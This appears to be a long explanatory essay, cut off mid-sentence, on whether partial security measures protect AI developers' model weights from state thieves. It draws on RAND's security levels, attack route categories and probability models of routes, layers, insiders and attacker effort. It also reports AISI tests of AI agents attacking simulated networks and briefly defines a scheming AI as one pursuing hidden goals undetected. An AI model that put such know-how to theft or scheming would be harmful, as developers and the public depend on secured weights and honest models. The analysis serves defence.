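# Does partial security protect AI labs from nation-state attackers?

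## The claim and the security scale behind it

The most valuable asset of a company that develops advanced AI is its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the files that hold them can run the model without the developer. Researchers in AI safety and computer security disagree about how well companies need to guard these files, and against whom. Keeping out the intelligence services of the most capable states would be much harder than keeping out ordinary criminals, and it would cost far more and disrupt a company's work far more.

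One view is that partial security achieves little. Partial security here means protection above ordinary company practice but below what would stop a top-priority state operation. On this view, a company that cannot keep out a determined and well-funded state operation will lose its model weights anyway, so almost all the money it spent on lesser protection was wasted. Alignment research, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, is supposedly different because each advance makes systems somewhat safer, even if nobody ever solves the whole problem. If that is right, anyone with a limited budget should hesitate to spend it on partial security.

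### Why anyone would steal weights

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, focuses on weights because they combine all the computing power, training data and improvements in method that go into an advanced model. Sella Nevo, the report's lead author, gave the same reason in an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, and cited an estimate that OpenAI's GPT-4 cost $78 million. A thief avoids that expense. To use the copied model, the thief needs its architecture, which the weights may reveal, and enough computing power to run it. RAND put the running cost in 2024 at under half a cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words. RAND's follow-up report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), describes what the thief gets as "immediate, deployable capability",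 with no further research needed.

A thief's use for that capability is less obvious. Banerjee's *Why Steal Model Weights?* reviews the possible motives and finds several of them weak. A state such as Russia could hardly make money by selling public access to a stolen model, because the original developer has more chips and lower costs. Weights alone reveal the architecture but little else about how the developer built the model. Another government might pay $100 million or more for a copy, but it has little reason to if freely downloadable models are only a couple of months behind the best ones.

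Other motives are more convincing. A thief can retrain the model to remove its safety restrictions and then use it for mass surveillance or weapons development. A state could also steal a model that the developer uses only in-house. If that model speeds up AI research, it would speed up the thief's research too. Banerjee gives the example of a model that makes research five times faster, which could let a lagging country overtake the leader. Banerjee thinks a model that doesn't speed up research may not be worth much to a state. The case for the highest level of security rests mainly on models that do speed up research.

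### Two kinds of return

A threshold return is a benefit that stays near zero until investment reaches a certain level, then jumps. A bridge is an example, because it carries no traffic until it is finished. A continuous return is a benefit that grows a little with each unit of investment, as when a homeowner insulates a house one wall at a time. The figures in this table are invented, with full spending and full benefit both set at 100.

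| Spending | Benefit with a threshold return | Benefit with a continuous return |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 1 | 35 |
| 50 | 2 | 60 |
| 75 | 5 | 80 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

Someone who can only ever spend 50 gets a benefit of 2 if returns have a threshold and 60 if they are continuous. For someone who has already spent 75, spending the last 25 adds 95 with a threshold and 20 with continuous returns. A threshold is therefore a reason to keep spending if it can be reached, and a reason not to start only if it can't.

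Real curves can mix the two. A company might get a third of the possible benefit from moderate protection and the rest only at the top level. Moderate protection would then be worth having, even though most of the benefit comes at the top. Much of the disagreement about partial security is over how much benefit moderate protection provides, which is obscured by the slogan that half measures are useless.

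### RAND's scale of attackers and defences

The debate borrows its vocabulary from RAND's 2024 report. RAND interviewed 32 experts, among them national security officials and security staff at AI companies, and sorted attacking operations into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5. It then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to stop operations of the matching class. The definitions, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint, come to this:

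| Class | People, time and budget for one operation | Typical attackers | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with some expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyists, untargeted attacks | SL1: can likely thwart amateur attempts |
| OC2 | One broadly capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers, capable groups on low-priority jobs | SL2: can likely thwart most opportunistic professional efforts |
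| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; also insiders with fewer resources but real access | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3: can likely thwart criminal syndicates or insider threats |
| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources | Many leading state-sponsored groups and foreign intelligence agencies | SL4: can likely thwart most standard operations by leading institutions |
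| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion, with access built up over decades | The few operations that the most capable states rank highest | SL5: could plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority operations |

The classes describe operations rather than countries, so the same intelligence service can run an OC4 operation against one target and an OC5 operation against another. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each mount more than a hundred OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers only a handful. An OC5 operation involves thousands of person-years of work, compared with about a hundred for OC4, and has a hundred times the budget.

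The defences at the lower levels are mostly good ordinary practice. SL2, for instance, includes keeping weights on servers and off laptops, guarding data centres and having regular outside reviews. At SL3 a company must also defend against its own staff, so it cuts the number of people with access to the weights and lets the rest work with them only through software that makes copying difficult. SL4 moves critical protections from software to hardware, including a physical cap on how fast data can leave the system that stores the weights. At SL5, weights that are not in production use sit on a completely isolated network, with protection equivalent to that for top-secret government material. The number of independent layers of defence rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

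RAND defines an SL5 system as one that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart *most*" top-priority operations (emphasis added), which is a weaker claim than the "can likely thwart" it uses for the four levels below. A company at SL5 would still lose to some of these operations. In an online exchange about Anthropic's safety plans, one advocate of "state-proof" security said that a top-priority Chinese operation should have an 80 to 90 per cent chance of failing over two years, which he took to be roughly SL5. A sceptic with a background in formal security work answered that no measures could protect a file in active use that well. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible, and that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community.

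The experts RAND consulted largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed much more about the upper levels, where the threshold supposedly lies. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. SL4 and SL5 would add little if the first group is right, and the supposed jump in protection at SL5 would not happen if the second is.

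### Why five levels do not show a threshold

RAND describes its classes of attacker capacity as "thresholds along a continuum of capabilities, not step changes between completely distinct groups". For example, an operation with 300 people and $80 million fits neither the OC4 description nor the OC5 one. A company that has gone well beyond SL4 without reaching SL5 might stop such an operation. Because the security scale records only whole levels, it can suggest that a company gains nothing by being halfway between SL4 and SL5.

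To build the levels, RAND first had experts rate how feasible each method of attack was for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). It then generally assigned the defence against a given method to the lowest level whose matching attackers scored above 1, which turned graded ratings into yes-or-no entries on a list. RAND also adjusted the lists through repeated consultation with the experts, so the levels are not simply the output of a formula. But the sharp boundaries between levels come from this sorting, and they don't show how much harm a company avoids at each point on the scale.

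Even if attackers' abilities form a continuum, the benefit of security may not increase continuously. Suppose that only one state would do serious damage with stolen weights, and that it will certainly mount a billion-dollar operation to get them. Then protection that stops every lesser attacker is worth very little. The threshold claim therefore depends on assumptions about who will try to steal the weights, how hard they will try, and how much damage a single theft would do, none of which can be inferred from the numbering of the security levels.

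### Who makes the claim

Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows the safety practices of AI companies, comes closest to stating the security half of the claim outright. He holds that most of the benefit of security requires SL5, and that the SL3 or SL4 that companies' published plans pointed to at the time was very inadequate. He argues that if a rival can immediately steal a model that is as useful to its developer as making all its employees ten times faster, the rival's research speeds up too and the developer's lead shrinks. If the developer then spends some months making sure its next system is safe, the rival will use that time to overtake it, so the developer cannot give safety much priority without losing the race. *Lock Down the Labs*, part of the *Situational Awareness* essay series on the race to advanced AI, contains an earlier version of this argument, in which a "healthy lead" gives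 the United States room to get safety right.

The argument is good for the case it describes, immediate theft. But if weaker protection delays the thief by six months, the developer keeps some of its lead for that time, and the benefit grows continuously with the delay. The thief's gain may also be limited. Stein-Perlman estimates that a model of this kind would make overall progress only about three times faster, because computing power matters more to AI progress than labour does. A rival short of chips would presumably gain less from the same stolen file. Neither point makes SL4 adequate, and Stein-Perlman's "most" allows for some benefit below SL5, but the argument does not establish that this benefit is close to zero. State-proof security would also slow safety research a great deal, as Dan Braun stresses in *Implications of the AI security gap*.

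Asher Brass drew the line between SL4 and SL5 in a comment on *What's the Short Timeline Plan?* (2025) by Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. Hobbhahn asked what AI companies would need at a minimum if they built an AI able to replace a top researcher by 2027. One of his two conditions was SL4 or higher by the time such a system exists. Without it, he argued, most other alignment work would have drastically less impact, because nobody could guarantee that whoever ended up with the weights would apply that work. Brass replied that a company at SL4 should expect a top state to steal the weights if that state makes the theft a top priority. Plans that rely on the United States keeping its lead and using it responsibly would therefore need more than SL4.

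The first part of Brass's comment follows almost directly from the definitions, since RAND designed SL4 to stop standard state operations but not top-priority ones. It applies only if a state makes the theft a top priority, and it leaves open how likely that is and how useful SL4 is if no state does. The part about the American lead is more substantive, and it returns to the race Stein-Perlman describes.

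Hobbhahn softened his minimum after another commenter objected that things could go well without SL4, even if only by luck, and that the measures in the plan could be worth taking because they reduce risk, without each being strictly necessary. He accepted this and said it would be more accurate to describe going without such measures as a risk clearly above what he was willing to take, or thought humanity should take. He added that this level was well below certain catastrophe. A limit on acceptable risk doesn't imply that the benefit of security jumps at that limit. A person can refuse to fly with an airline whose crash rate is above a certain level and still agree that every reduction in the rate saves lives.

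The most extreme version comes from a short forum post, which argued that if the leading company cannot stop critical models from leaking to careless actors, "approximately nothing else matters". The argument concerns the loss of safety measures as well as racing. Many of these measures depend on how a developer runs a model, such as monitoring what it does, filtering requests and restricting its access to other systems. A thief who runs a copy can leave them out. Only properties of the model itself would survive the theft, and only if the thief did not want to remove them. The author concluded that making a model safe to steal is much harder than making one safe to deploy.

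One commenter called this "somewhat overstated". If safety adds little to the cost of building and running AI, careful developers might be able to outcompete reckless ones, particularly if they start with most of the world's computing power, as long as attack is not too much easier than defence. A reckless actor who could use a stolen model to cause a catastrophe with few resources would not need to outcompete anyone. The commenter also agreed that securing weights is underrated, and possibly the most valuable thing to work on at the margin. Another commenter argued that the world could face several problems that are each enough to cause disaster, such as a failure to align very capable systems at all, and that each of them would then matter as long as the others might be solved. These objections seriously weaken the claim that "nothing else matters", but have much less force against the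 narrower view that a leak of a critical model would be very bad.

No single author seems to have made the full argument that security helps only at the top level while alignment helps step by step. This section combines it from three sources. Stein-Perlman claims that most of the benefit of security lies at SL5, Brass warns that SL4 fails against a top state that tries hard enough, and Hobbhahn says that alignment work loses much of its value if the weights are not safe. The alignment half has the least support. Hobbhahn's plan comes closest to supporting it, because he treats most safety techniques as imperfect and proposes stacking them so that each removes some of the risk. But his plan also sets a minimum condition for alignment, which is that the first AI that greatly speeds up alignment research must not be successfully scheming, meaning pursuing hidden goals without its developers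 being able to detect or stop it.

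## Why one open route can cancel the rest of the defence

One reason to expect a threshold in security is that the attacker chooses where to attack. A company has to guard every attack route, meaning every way to reach or copy the weights, while a thief needs only one. RAND gives the example of a company whose security is thorough, except that less well-guarded copies of the weights exist elsewhere. A thief can take one of those copies, so guarding the main one doesn't prevent the theft.

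If many routes are open, closing most of them may barely reduce the chance of theft, while closing the last few reduces it a great deal. Whether this applies to AI companies depends on how many routes a given attacker can use and whether an attacker who gets past one barrier then meets another.

### The 38 routes

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* sorts 38 attack routes into nine categories, which range from exploiting software flaws to bribing staff and breaking into buildings. RAND's researchers included a route if they found evidence that someone had used it successfully against a real system. They included a few others because several experts vouched for cases that never became public, or because most of the experts who commented thought the method was new but likely to work.

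RAND's experts rated each route from 1 to 5. Each point covers a 20-point range in the chance of success, so a 1 means up to 20 per cent and a 5 means more than 80 per cent. The experts gave estimates, then commented on drafts, then argued over the scores in workshops. Most commented on fewer than half of the routes. Some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, so the published scores are a rough centre of opinion rather than a calculated average.

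The table gives the highest score in each category for each class of attacker.

| Kind of route | Number of routes | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Stealing or misusing login credentials | 4 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Breaking the access control system | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Going around the main security system | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
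| Attacks specific to AI systems | 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Reaching isolated networks, eavesdropping | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Physical access | 7 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Suppliers | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Human intelligence, such as bribery | 5 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

Better-resourced attackers have more routes to choose from, and the largest increase is between individual hackers at OC2 and the criminal syndicates and insiders at OC3. If every score above 1 counts as usable, an OC1 operation has 10 usable routes, OC2 has 15, OC3 has 29, OC4 has 37 and OC5 has all 38. Between OC4 and OC5, the main change is in how well the routes work, with the number scoring 5 rising from 9 to 20.

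RAND highlights eight routes that are probably infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5. Three involve physical access, two involve human intelligence, and the other three each come from a different category. (The published scores contain a ninth, a military takeover, which scores above 1 only for OC5.) A company worried only about criminals can reasonably leave these routes open, but one that wants to stop states has to close them. Most have little to do with ordinary hacking, so spending more on software security would not help much.

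As with the security levels, the experts agreed less about the strongest attackers, whose scores matter most for the threshold claim. They also disagreed more about spies, suppliers and physical access than about ordinary digital attacks. The scores date from 2024. In RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, AI agents solved each of a set of hacking exercises in under an hour, with little guidance and for less than $20 in total. People with AI assistance had struggled with the same exercises in an earlier study. The low scores for amateurs therefore probably understate what they can do now, although hacking exercises differ from real company networks.

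### When any one route is enough

Suppose that route i gives a thief a chance p_i of getting the weights, and that success or failure on one route has no bearing on the others. The company keeps its weights only if every route fails. Route i fails with a chance of 1 − p_i, and for independent routes these chances multiply, so

P(theft) = 1 − Π(1 − p_i)

where Π stands for the product over all the routes. As an illustration, take a company with ten routes that each work 50 per cent of the time, and a thief who tries them all. The chance that all ten fail is one half multiplied by itself ten times, or about 0.1 per cent.

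| Routes closed | Chance of theft | Chance of holding out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 96.9% | 3.1% |
| 8 | 75% | 25% |
| 9 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 0% | 100% |

Closing the first five routes lowers the chance of theft by three percentage points, and closing the last five lowers it by almost 97. But each closure, including the first, doubles the company's chance of avoiding theft. For a company that will stop after five, the chance of theft is the better measure, because the expected damage depends on it. For a company that will close all ten, the early closures are not wasted, because it could not get the chance of theft to zero without them.

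The step is even sharper if the thief has the time or money to try only one route, because the chance of theft then stays at 50 per cent until the company closes the tenth route.

These results depend on the routes being equally open. Suppose instead that there are three routes, which work 90, 50 and 10 per cent of the time. A thief who tries them all succeeds 95.5 per cent of the time. If the company closes the easiest route first, that falls to 55 per cent, and closing the next easiest brings it down to 10 per cent. The first two repairs each reduce the risk substantially, so there is no long run of repairs that make little difference. Closing the hardest route first would have reduced the thief's chance of success only from 95.5 to 95 per cent.

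RAND's scores suggest that companies are closer to this uneven case when they face weak attackers. For an OC2 operation, only two routes score 4 and none scores 5, so fixing a handful of common weaknesses could help a lot. An OC5 operation has 20 routes that score 5, and would still have ten of them if the company closed the other ten. The flat stretch therefore applies mostly to defence against the strongest attackers.

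The scores can't be put straight into the formula, though, because RAND counts an attack as successful if it brings the thief closer to the weights, even if several more steps remain. Taking the middle of each score's range and ignoring every route that scores 1 gives an amateur with $1,000 a 99 per cent chance of stealing the weights from an average technology company. That result is absurd and contradicts the definition of SL1, the level of protection that the scores assume, which can supposedly thwart most amateurs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, whose later study lists 44 routes to algorithmic insights (the methods and know-how behind a model), note that distinct routes can independently lead to a theft, but that a real campaign will typically chain several of them together.

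The illustration also oversimplifies by assuming that a company can close a route completely. Most security measures only make a route harder to use. If the company halves the thief's chance on all ten routes, from 50 to 25 per cent, the overall chance of theft is still 94 per cent. At 5 per cent per route it is 40 per cent, and at 1 per cent it is just under 10 per cent. When the individual chances are this small, the total is close to their sum, so lowering the chance on one route lowers the total by almost the same amount. RAND assumes that there are routes security experts do not yet know about, so the company cannot reduce the total to zero.

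### When the thief must pass every layer

Defence in depth, the arrangement of several layers so that an attacker must defeat all of them, has the opposite arithmetic. If the thief has a chance q_j of passing layer j, and the layers are independent, then

P(theft) = Π q_j

If a thief gets through each of four layers 80 per cent of the time, the chance of theft is 41 per cent. Adding a fifth layer that the thief passes half the time cuts this to 20 per cent. Each layer is weak on its own, but together they stop about four thefts in five. Even the first layer takes 20 percentage points off the chance of theft, while the fourth takes off about ten.

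The same calculation gives some idea of what the security levels could add as the number of independent layers rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If a thief had an 80 per cent chance of passing each layer, the chance of theft would be 64 per cent at SL3, 41 per cent at SL4 and 17 per cent at SL5. If the thief had a 50 per cent chance of passing each layer, it would be 25 per cent, 6 per cent and 0.4 per cent. These figures are invented, and the layers at SL5 should also be better, but the number of layers alone does not produce a sudden gain in protection at SL5.

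Independence is central to RAND's definition, which requires layers "each believed to remain secure even if all other layers are completely undermined". Reviewers are supposed to test each layer separately and count the failure of one as a failure of the whole system, even if the other layers would have stopped the thief.

*Redundancy and Reliability* (Cheng, 2005) shows that adding redundancy to a system that people run can make it less reliable, because people free ride on one another's efforts. A reviewer who knows that two colleagues will check the same request may not check it carefully. This is a good reason to test each layer as though it were the only one, since doing so makes this carelessness easier to find.

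### Which parts of a lab fit which sum

Real companies contain both structures. A route usually has layers of its own, so each p_i in the first formula is a product of the chances of passing those layers. The overall protection depends on how many layers cover every route and how many cover only one.

The outer parts of a company look most like a set of alternative routes, because a thief can start with whichever of the many laptops, accounts, suppliers and employees is weakest. The systems that hold the weights can look more like a series of layers, but only if the company builds them that way. At SL3, for example, RAND recommends that the company keep its weights in a few centrally managed places, where researchers cannot simply make another copy. This removes some routes and forces many of the others through the same checkpoints.

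A shared checkpoint can reduce the risk of theft more than many separate repairs. Suppose that the ten 50 per cent routes from the earlier illustration all lead to one final barrier, which a thief gets past 20 per cent of the time. The chance of theft falls from 99.9 per cent to 20 per cent, even though all ten routes remain open. But if three of the routes avoid the barrier, the chance of theft is 90 per cent. An output limit, the cap on outgoing data that SL4 requires, is such a barrier against theft over the network. It does not stop someone from walking out with the storage hardware, and preventing someone from copying a model through its answers requires other defences.

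How tightly a company can restrict access to its weights depends on what it uses them for. Answering customers' questions only requires passing text in and out, so a narrow interface is enough. Research is harder to confine. According to RAND, many existing workflows, including popular software for debugging and for studying how models work internally, give the user full access to the weights and so would not meet the SL3 requirements. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) is much more optimistic about SL5 than the 2024 report was, and proposes facilities that companies could build now with proven technologies. The designs strictly separate the parts of the system and use one-way data links. However, they protect trained models in use and don't solve the harder problem of securing the research environment.

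### What one insider does to both sums

Both formulas assume independence, and insiders are the most obvious reason to doubt that assumption. The experts RAND consulted generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk and that the threat applies to many of the nine categories. A single employee may hold credentials, know where the cameras are and have authority to approve software changes. An outsider who takes over that employee's computer gets some of the same advantages.

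A single route around every layer can greatly raise the chance of theft. If a thief has a 20 per cent chance of passing each of four strong layers, the chance of theft is 0.16 per cent. If there is also a 5 per cent chance that the thief has recruited someone who can bypass all four, it rises to about 5.2 per cent, more than thirty times as high. Adding more layers that the same person can bypass will never bring it below 5 per cent. If the insider has to face one of the four layers like anyone else, it drops to about 1.2 per cent. An insider makes less difference when the layers are weak. With the four layers that a thief passes 80 per cent of the time, the same insider raises the chance of theft only from 41 to 44 per cent.

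A shared cause makes the first formula too pessimistic for alternative routes. Suppose all ten 50 per cent routes need help from the same administrator, whom the thief has a 50 per cent chance of recruiting. The chance of theft is 50 per cent, not 99.9 per cent, because the ten routes succeed or fail together. The company can also close all ten with one fix, such as taking away the administrator's power to act alone.

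The benefit of layered defence depends on the layers being independent, and several of RAND's measures protect that independence. At SL3, at least two people must approve any update to sensitive code. At SL4, changes to the software that gives access to the weights must wait at least 24 hours, so that an attacker who controls several employees' computers cannot propose and approve a change overnight. Guards and electronic systems must also prevent any one or two people from physically reaching the weights without further approval.

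### The economics of the weakest link

Economists have studied the same structures in public goods, which benefit everyone in a group whether or not they contributed to them. They had usually assumed that the group gets the sum of its members' contributions. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that it sometimes gets only the smallest contribution, as when each person is responsible for one link of a chain. In other cases it gets the largest, as when many people pursue a single prize and one success is enough for everybody.

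Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* (2004) applies these distinctions to computer systems and illustrates them with a city wall. The wall's strength may depend on the sum of everyone's work or, if attackers will come over at the lowest point, only on the least effort. If there are several walls, one behind another, only the highest matters. Alternative attack routes resemble the wall with a low point. Defence in depth is closer to the several walls, but only loosely, because a lower wall still stops some attackers.

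Varian then asked how much effort each party would choose to make if it had to pay for its own. In the weakest-link case, nobody wants to do more than the least willing party, because extra effort costs money and adds nothing to reliability. The system's reliability therefore depends on the party with the lowest benefit relative to cost. When parties differ in their costs, adding more of them makes the system less reliable, since a newcomer may be less willing than the rest. If reliability depended on the parties' total effort instead, adding more of them would make the system more reliable.

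This describes an AI company and its suppliers fairly well. The company would lose a great deal if someone stole its weights, while a firm that maintains its cooling system would lose one customer. At SL3, RAND's concern with suppliers extends to air conditioning. Varian's problem is less serious inside the company, because management can order each team to meet a standard.

Hirshleifer was more optimistic. He found that groups fall short of the ideal amount by less in the weakest-link case than when contributions add up, and by the most when only the best contribution counts. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, found the same pattern in experiments. This fits Varian's model, in which identical parties choose the socially best effort in the weakest-link case. Nobody can leave the work to others, because anyone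 who slacks lowers their own protection. Problems arise when the parties differ, as AI companies and their suppliers do.

When the weakest link decides the outcome, Varian recommends setting a required standard of care and holding liable any party that falls below it. Making parties pay for every failure, however careful they have been, does not in general produce the right level of effort in these cases. RAND's SL3 similarly requires any supplier whose staff, code or services could reach sensitive material to have security commensurate with the company's own, but it does not impose liability.

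None of this economics implies a minimum level of security below which spending is useless. In Varian's model, the chance that the defence succeeds rises smoothly with the lowest effort, so strengthening the weakest part always helps, and money is wasted only on parts that are already stronger than the rest. A company with half the budget it needs could bring every part of its defence to half the required strength. How much that would help depends on how capable the attackers are.

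## How the attacker's effort sets the threshold

In the formulas for routes and layers, an attacker's chance of success is fixed. A real attacker can raise that chance by spending more or trying again, or can decide that the weights aren't worth the effort. How much protection a company needs therefore depends on how much effort an attacker is willing to put into stealing its weights.

### Repeated attempts

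Independent attempts combine in the same way as independent routes. If each of n attempts succeeds with probability p, then

P(theft) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

| Chance per attempt | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 20 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 67% | 99% | almost 100% |
| 5% | 5% | 23% | 64% | 99% |
| 1% | 1% | 5% | 18% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% | 10% |

Stopping 19 out of 20 thefts would protect most of a bank's money, but it would not protect an AI company's weights, because a single successful theft gives the attacker a copy that the company cannot recall.

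RAND's experts scored the feasibility of a single operation, and RAND notes that the overall chance of success is higher if many operations are likely. The lowest score covers any chance up to 20 per cent. An attack route with a 20 per cent chance would therefore count as barely feasible, but an attacker who could try it 20 times would almost certainly succeed. Since the top cyber powers can each run more than a hundred standard operations a year, 20 attempts on one valuable target is plausible.

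As with alternative routes, early improvements reduce the risk less than later ones. If an attacker makes 20 attempts, halving each attempt's chance of success from 20 to 10 per cent lowers the overall chance of theft only from 99 to 88 per cent, while the next two halvings lower it to 64 and then 40 per cent.

Real attempts are rarely independent. Suppose there is a one in four chance that a company has a weakness that a particular attacker can use. Each attempt works 20 per cent of the time if the weakness exists and never works otherwise. The average chance per attempt is still 5 per cent, as in the second row of the table, but the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is only about 25 per cent instead of 64. A failed attempt can also show the attacker how the network is laid out, and it can alert the company. Banerjee suggests that a state might have only "one chance", because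 companies would tighten their security after a theft, but adds that many chances would be no surprise either, since security is hard.

AI makes repeated attempts cheap. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on a 32-step attack against a simulated corporate network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and a version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview did so in 6 of 10. At a 30 per cent success rate, an attacker making five attempts would have an 83 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that, on a different set of hacking tasks, even attempts with a very large computing budget cost about $10 on average.

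However, the simulated networks had no active defenders, and AISI did not penalise the models for setting off alerts. Each attempt also started afresh. At a real company, a thief whose first attempt sets off an alarm may find the second much harder, so these results are better evidence of how cheaply an attacker can try again than of how often an attack on a guarded company would succeed.

### Effort against effort

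Economists use contest functions to work out each side's chance of winning from the effort that both sides make. A common one is

p = a^m / (a^m + d^m)

where p is the chance of theft, a is the attacker's effort, d is the defender's effort and m is the decisiveness of the contest. The higher m is, the more an advantage in effort affects the result. The formula assumes that a unit of effort is equally effective on both sides.

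| Defence as a multiple of attack (d/a) | Chance of theft, m = 1 | m = 2 | m = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 80% | 94% | over 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 80% | 99.6% |
| 0.9 | 53% | 55% | 70% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1.1 | 48% | 45% | 32% |
| 2 | 33% | 20% | 0.4% |
| 4 | 20% | 6% | under 0.1% |

With m = 1, a company that raises its defence from a quarter to half of the attacker's effort lowers the chance of theft from 80 to 67 per cent. With m = 8, the same improvement gains it almost nothing, but going from slightly less effort than the attacker to slightly more lowers the chance of theft from 70 to 32 per cent. This is close to a threshold at the point where the two efforts are equal. If the attacker spends ten times as much, the company needs ten times the defence to reach that threshold.

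Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, worked out where the returns start to diminish. If m is 1 or less, they diminish from the start, so the first dollar of defence does the most good. If m is above 1, each extra dollar does more than the last until defence reaches ((m − 1)/(m + 1))^(1/m) of the attacker's effort, which is 58 per cent when m = 2 and 97 per cent when m = 8. The claim that half measures are useless therefore holds only if m is well above 1.

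Hirshleifer contrasted this ratio form with a difference form, in which only the gap between the two efforts matters:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(k(d − a)))

In the difference form, k sets how much a given gap in effort affects the attacker's chance of success. If k = 0.02 and effort is measured in millions of dollars, an attacker who spends $100 million against a defence of $50 million succeeds 73 per cent of the time. If both double their spending, that rises to 88 per cent, whereas the ratio form with m = 1 gives 67 per cent in both cases. If the difference form is right, a company in this position becomes more vulnerable when it only raises its spending in proportion to the attacker's.

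He expected the ratio form to suit idealised battles with full information, and the difference form to suit conflicts where information is poor, there are places to hide, and the winner gets tired or distracted. Espionage seems closer to the second, since the attacker works in secret and has many other targets.

In the ratio form, neither side ever gives up, because even a tiny effort wins everything against an opponent who makes none. In the difference form, the side that values the prize less may stop trying. In one of Hirshleifer's examples of this, a prize is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other. The first side spends about 66, and the second spends nothing and has a 6.7 per cent chance of winning. A state might likewise give up if a company valued keeping its weights much more than the state valued getting them, and the company might give up in the reverse case. The analogy is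 loose, because a company still has its own copy after a theft.

Decisiveness also affects whether an attacker should make one large attempt or many small ones. *Resource Distribution in Multiple Attacks Against a Single Target* (Levitin and Hausken, 2010) studies this choice for an attacker who can see the result of each attack and stop after a success. In the ratio form, if the attacker's whole budget equals the company's defence, one large attack succeeds half the time. If the defence is equally strong against every attack and m = 1, ten attacks that each use a tenth of the budget have a 61 per cent chance of at least one success. With m = 8, splitting the budget into even two attacks cuts the chance to under 1 per cent. The main threat to a company is therefore a single very large operation if the contest is decisive, and repeated smaller attacks if it is less so.

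### Estimating the decisiveness

One way to understand m is as a measure of how little luck matters. *Contest Functions*, by Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, describes models in which each side's performance depends on its effort and on chance, and the better performance wins. In these models, m is low when chance plays a large part and rises as chance matters less. In the limit, the side that makes more effort always wins. Any theft of weights involves some luck, such as whether an employee opens an infected file or whether an engineer looks at the right log on the right day. The threshold is sharp only if such accidents rarely decide the outcome.

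Tests by AISI and the security company Irregular give a hint of how an attacker's effort affects success. They gave AI models much larger token budgets for hacking tasks than testers usually allow, and the success rate rose by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the budget doubled. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30 per cent with 50 million. In the ratio form, that corresponds to an m of about 0.65, a very gentle curve on which doubling the effort raises the odds of success by a little over half.

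AISI's success rates are weak evidence about a single company because they are averages over many tasks, and an average can rise smoothly even if each task has a sharp threshold. About 8 per cent of the tasks, for instance, were solved only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. A company is more like one task than the whole collection. The tasks also stayed the same however many tokens the models used, whereas a company can respond to an attack.

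Money is also an imperfect measure of effort. In AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, increasing the token budget tenfold improved performance by up to 59 per cent. Over 18 months, newer models raised the average number of steps completed on the simulated corporate network from 1.7 to 9.8 with the same token budget. A company that spends as much on defence as attackers spent last year may therefore be far behind this year's attackers.

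The two sides may also get different returns on their spending. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compares AI agents on attack and defence exercises by working out how completed runs would have scored under lower spending limits. Success on the attack exercises rose with the budget, though very unevenly. Extra spending brought no meaningful improvement on the defence exercises, which involved investigating security records, because agents often just ran more searches after missing the key piece of evidence. Contest functions can allow for this difference by giving one side's effort more weight, which moves the threshold without making it less sharp. But investigating an attack is only one part of defence, so this result is little evidence of the value of locks or better network design.

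A proper estimate of m would need data on many contests at different levels of effort on both sides, including attacks that failed. Jia and colleagues explain why this is difficult even in fields with good records. Effort is hard to observe, so researchers use substitutes such as troop numbers. Each side also changes its effort during the contest. In an earlier study of basketball, Jia dropped games in which one team led by 20 points or more after three quarters, since coaches often rest their best players then. Even with good data, the main contest functions fit so similarly that telling them apart could take an unrealistic number of observations.

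The public record is a poor guide to the theft of model weights. Many of the national security experts who spoke to RAND said that the vast majority of the attacks they knew of by highly resourced states had never become public, so the record overrepresents clumsy operations. A company could learn more by paying outside testers to try to steal a decoy file with budgets of, say, $100,000, $1 million and $10 million, and recording how often each group succeeded. Such tests would show how quickly the success rate rises with spending at the lower end, but no company will pay for a billion-dollar test.

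### Whether the attack is worth making

An attacker who could succeed may still decide not to try. In simple terms, an attack is worth making if

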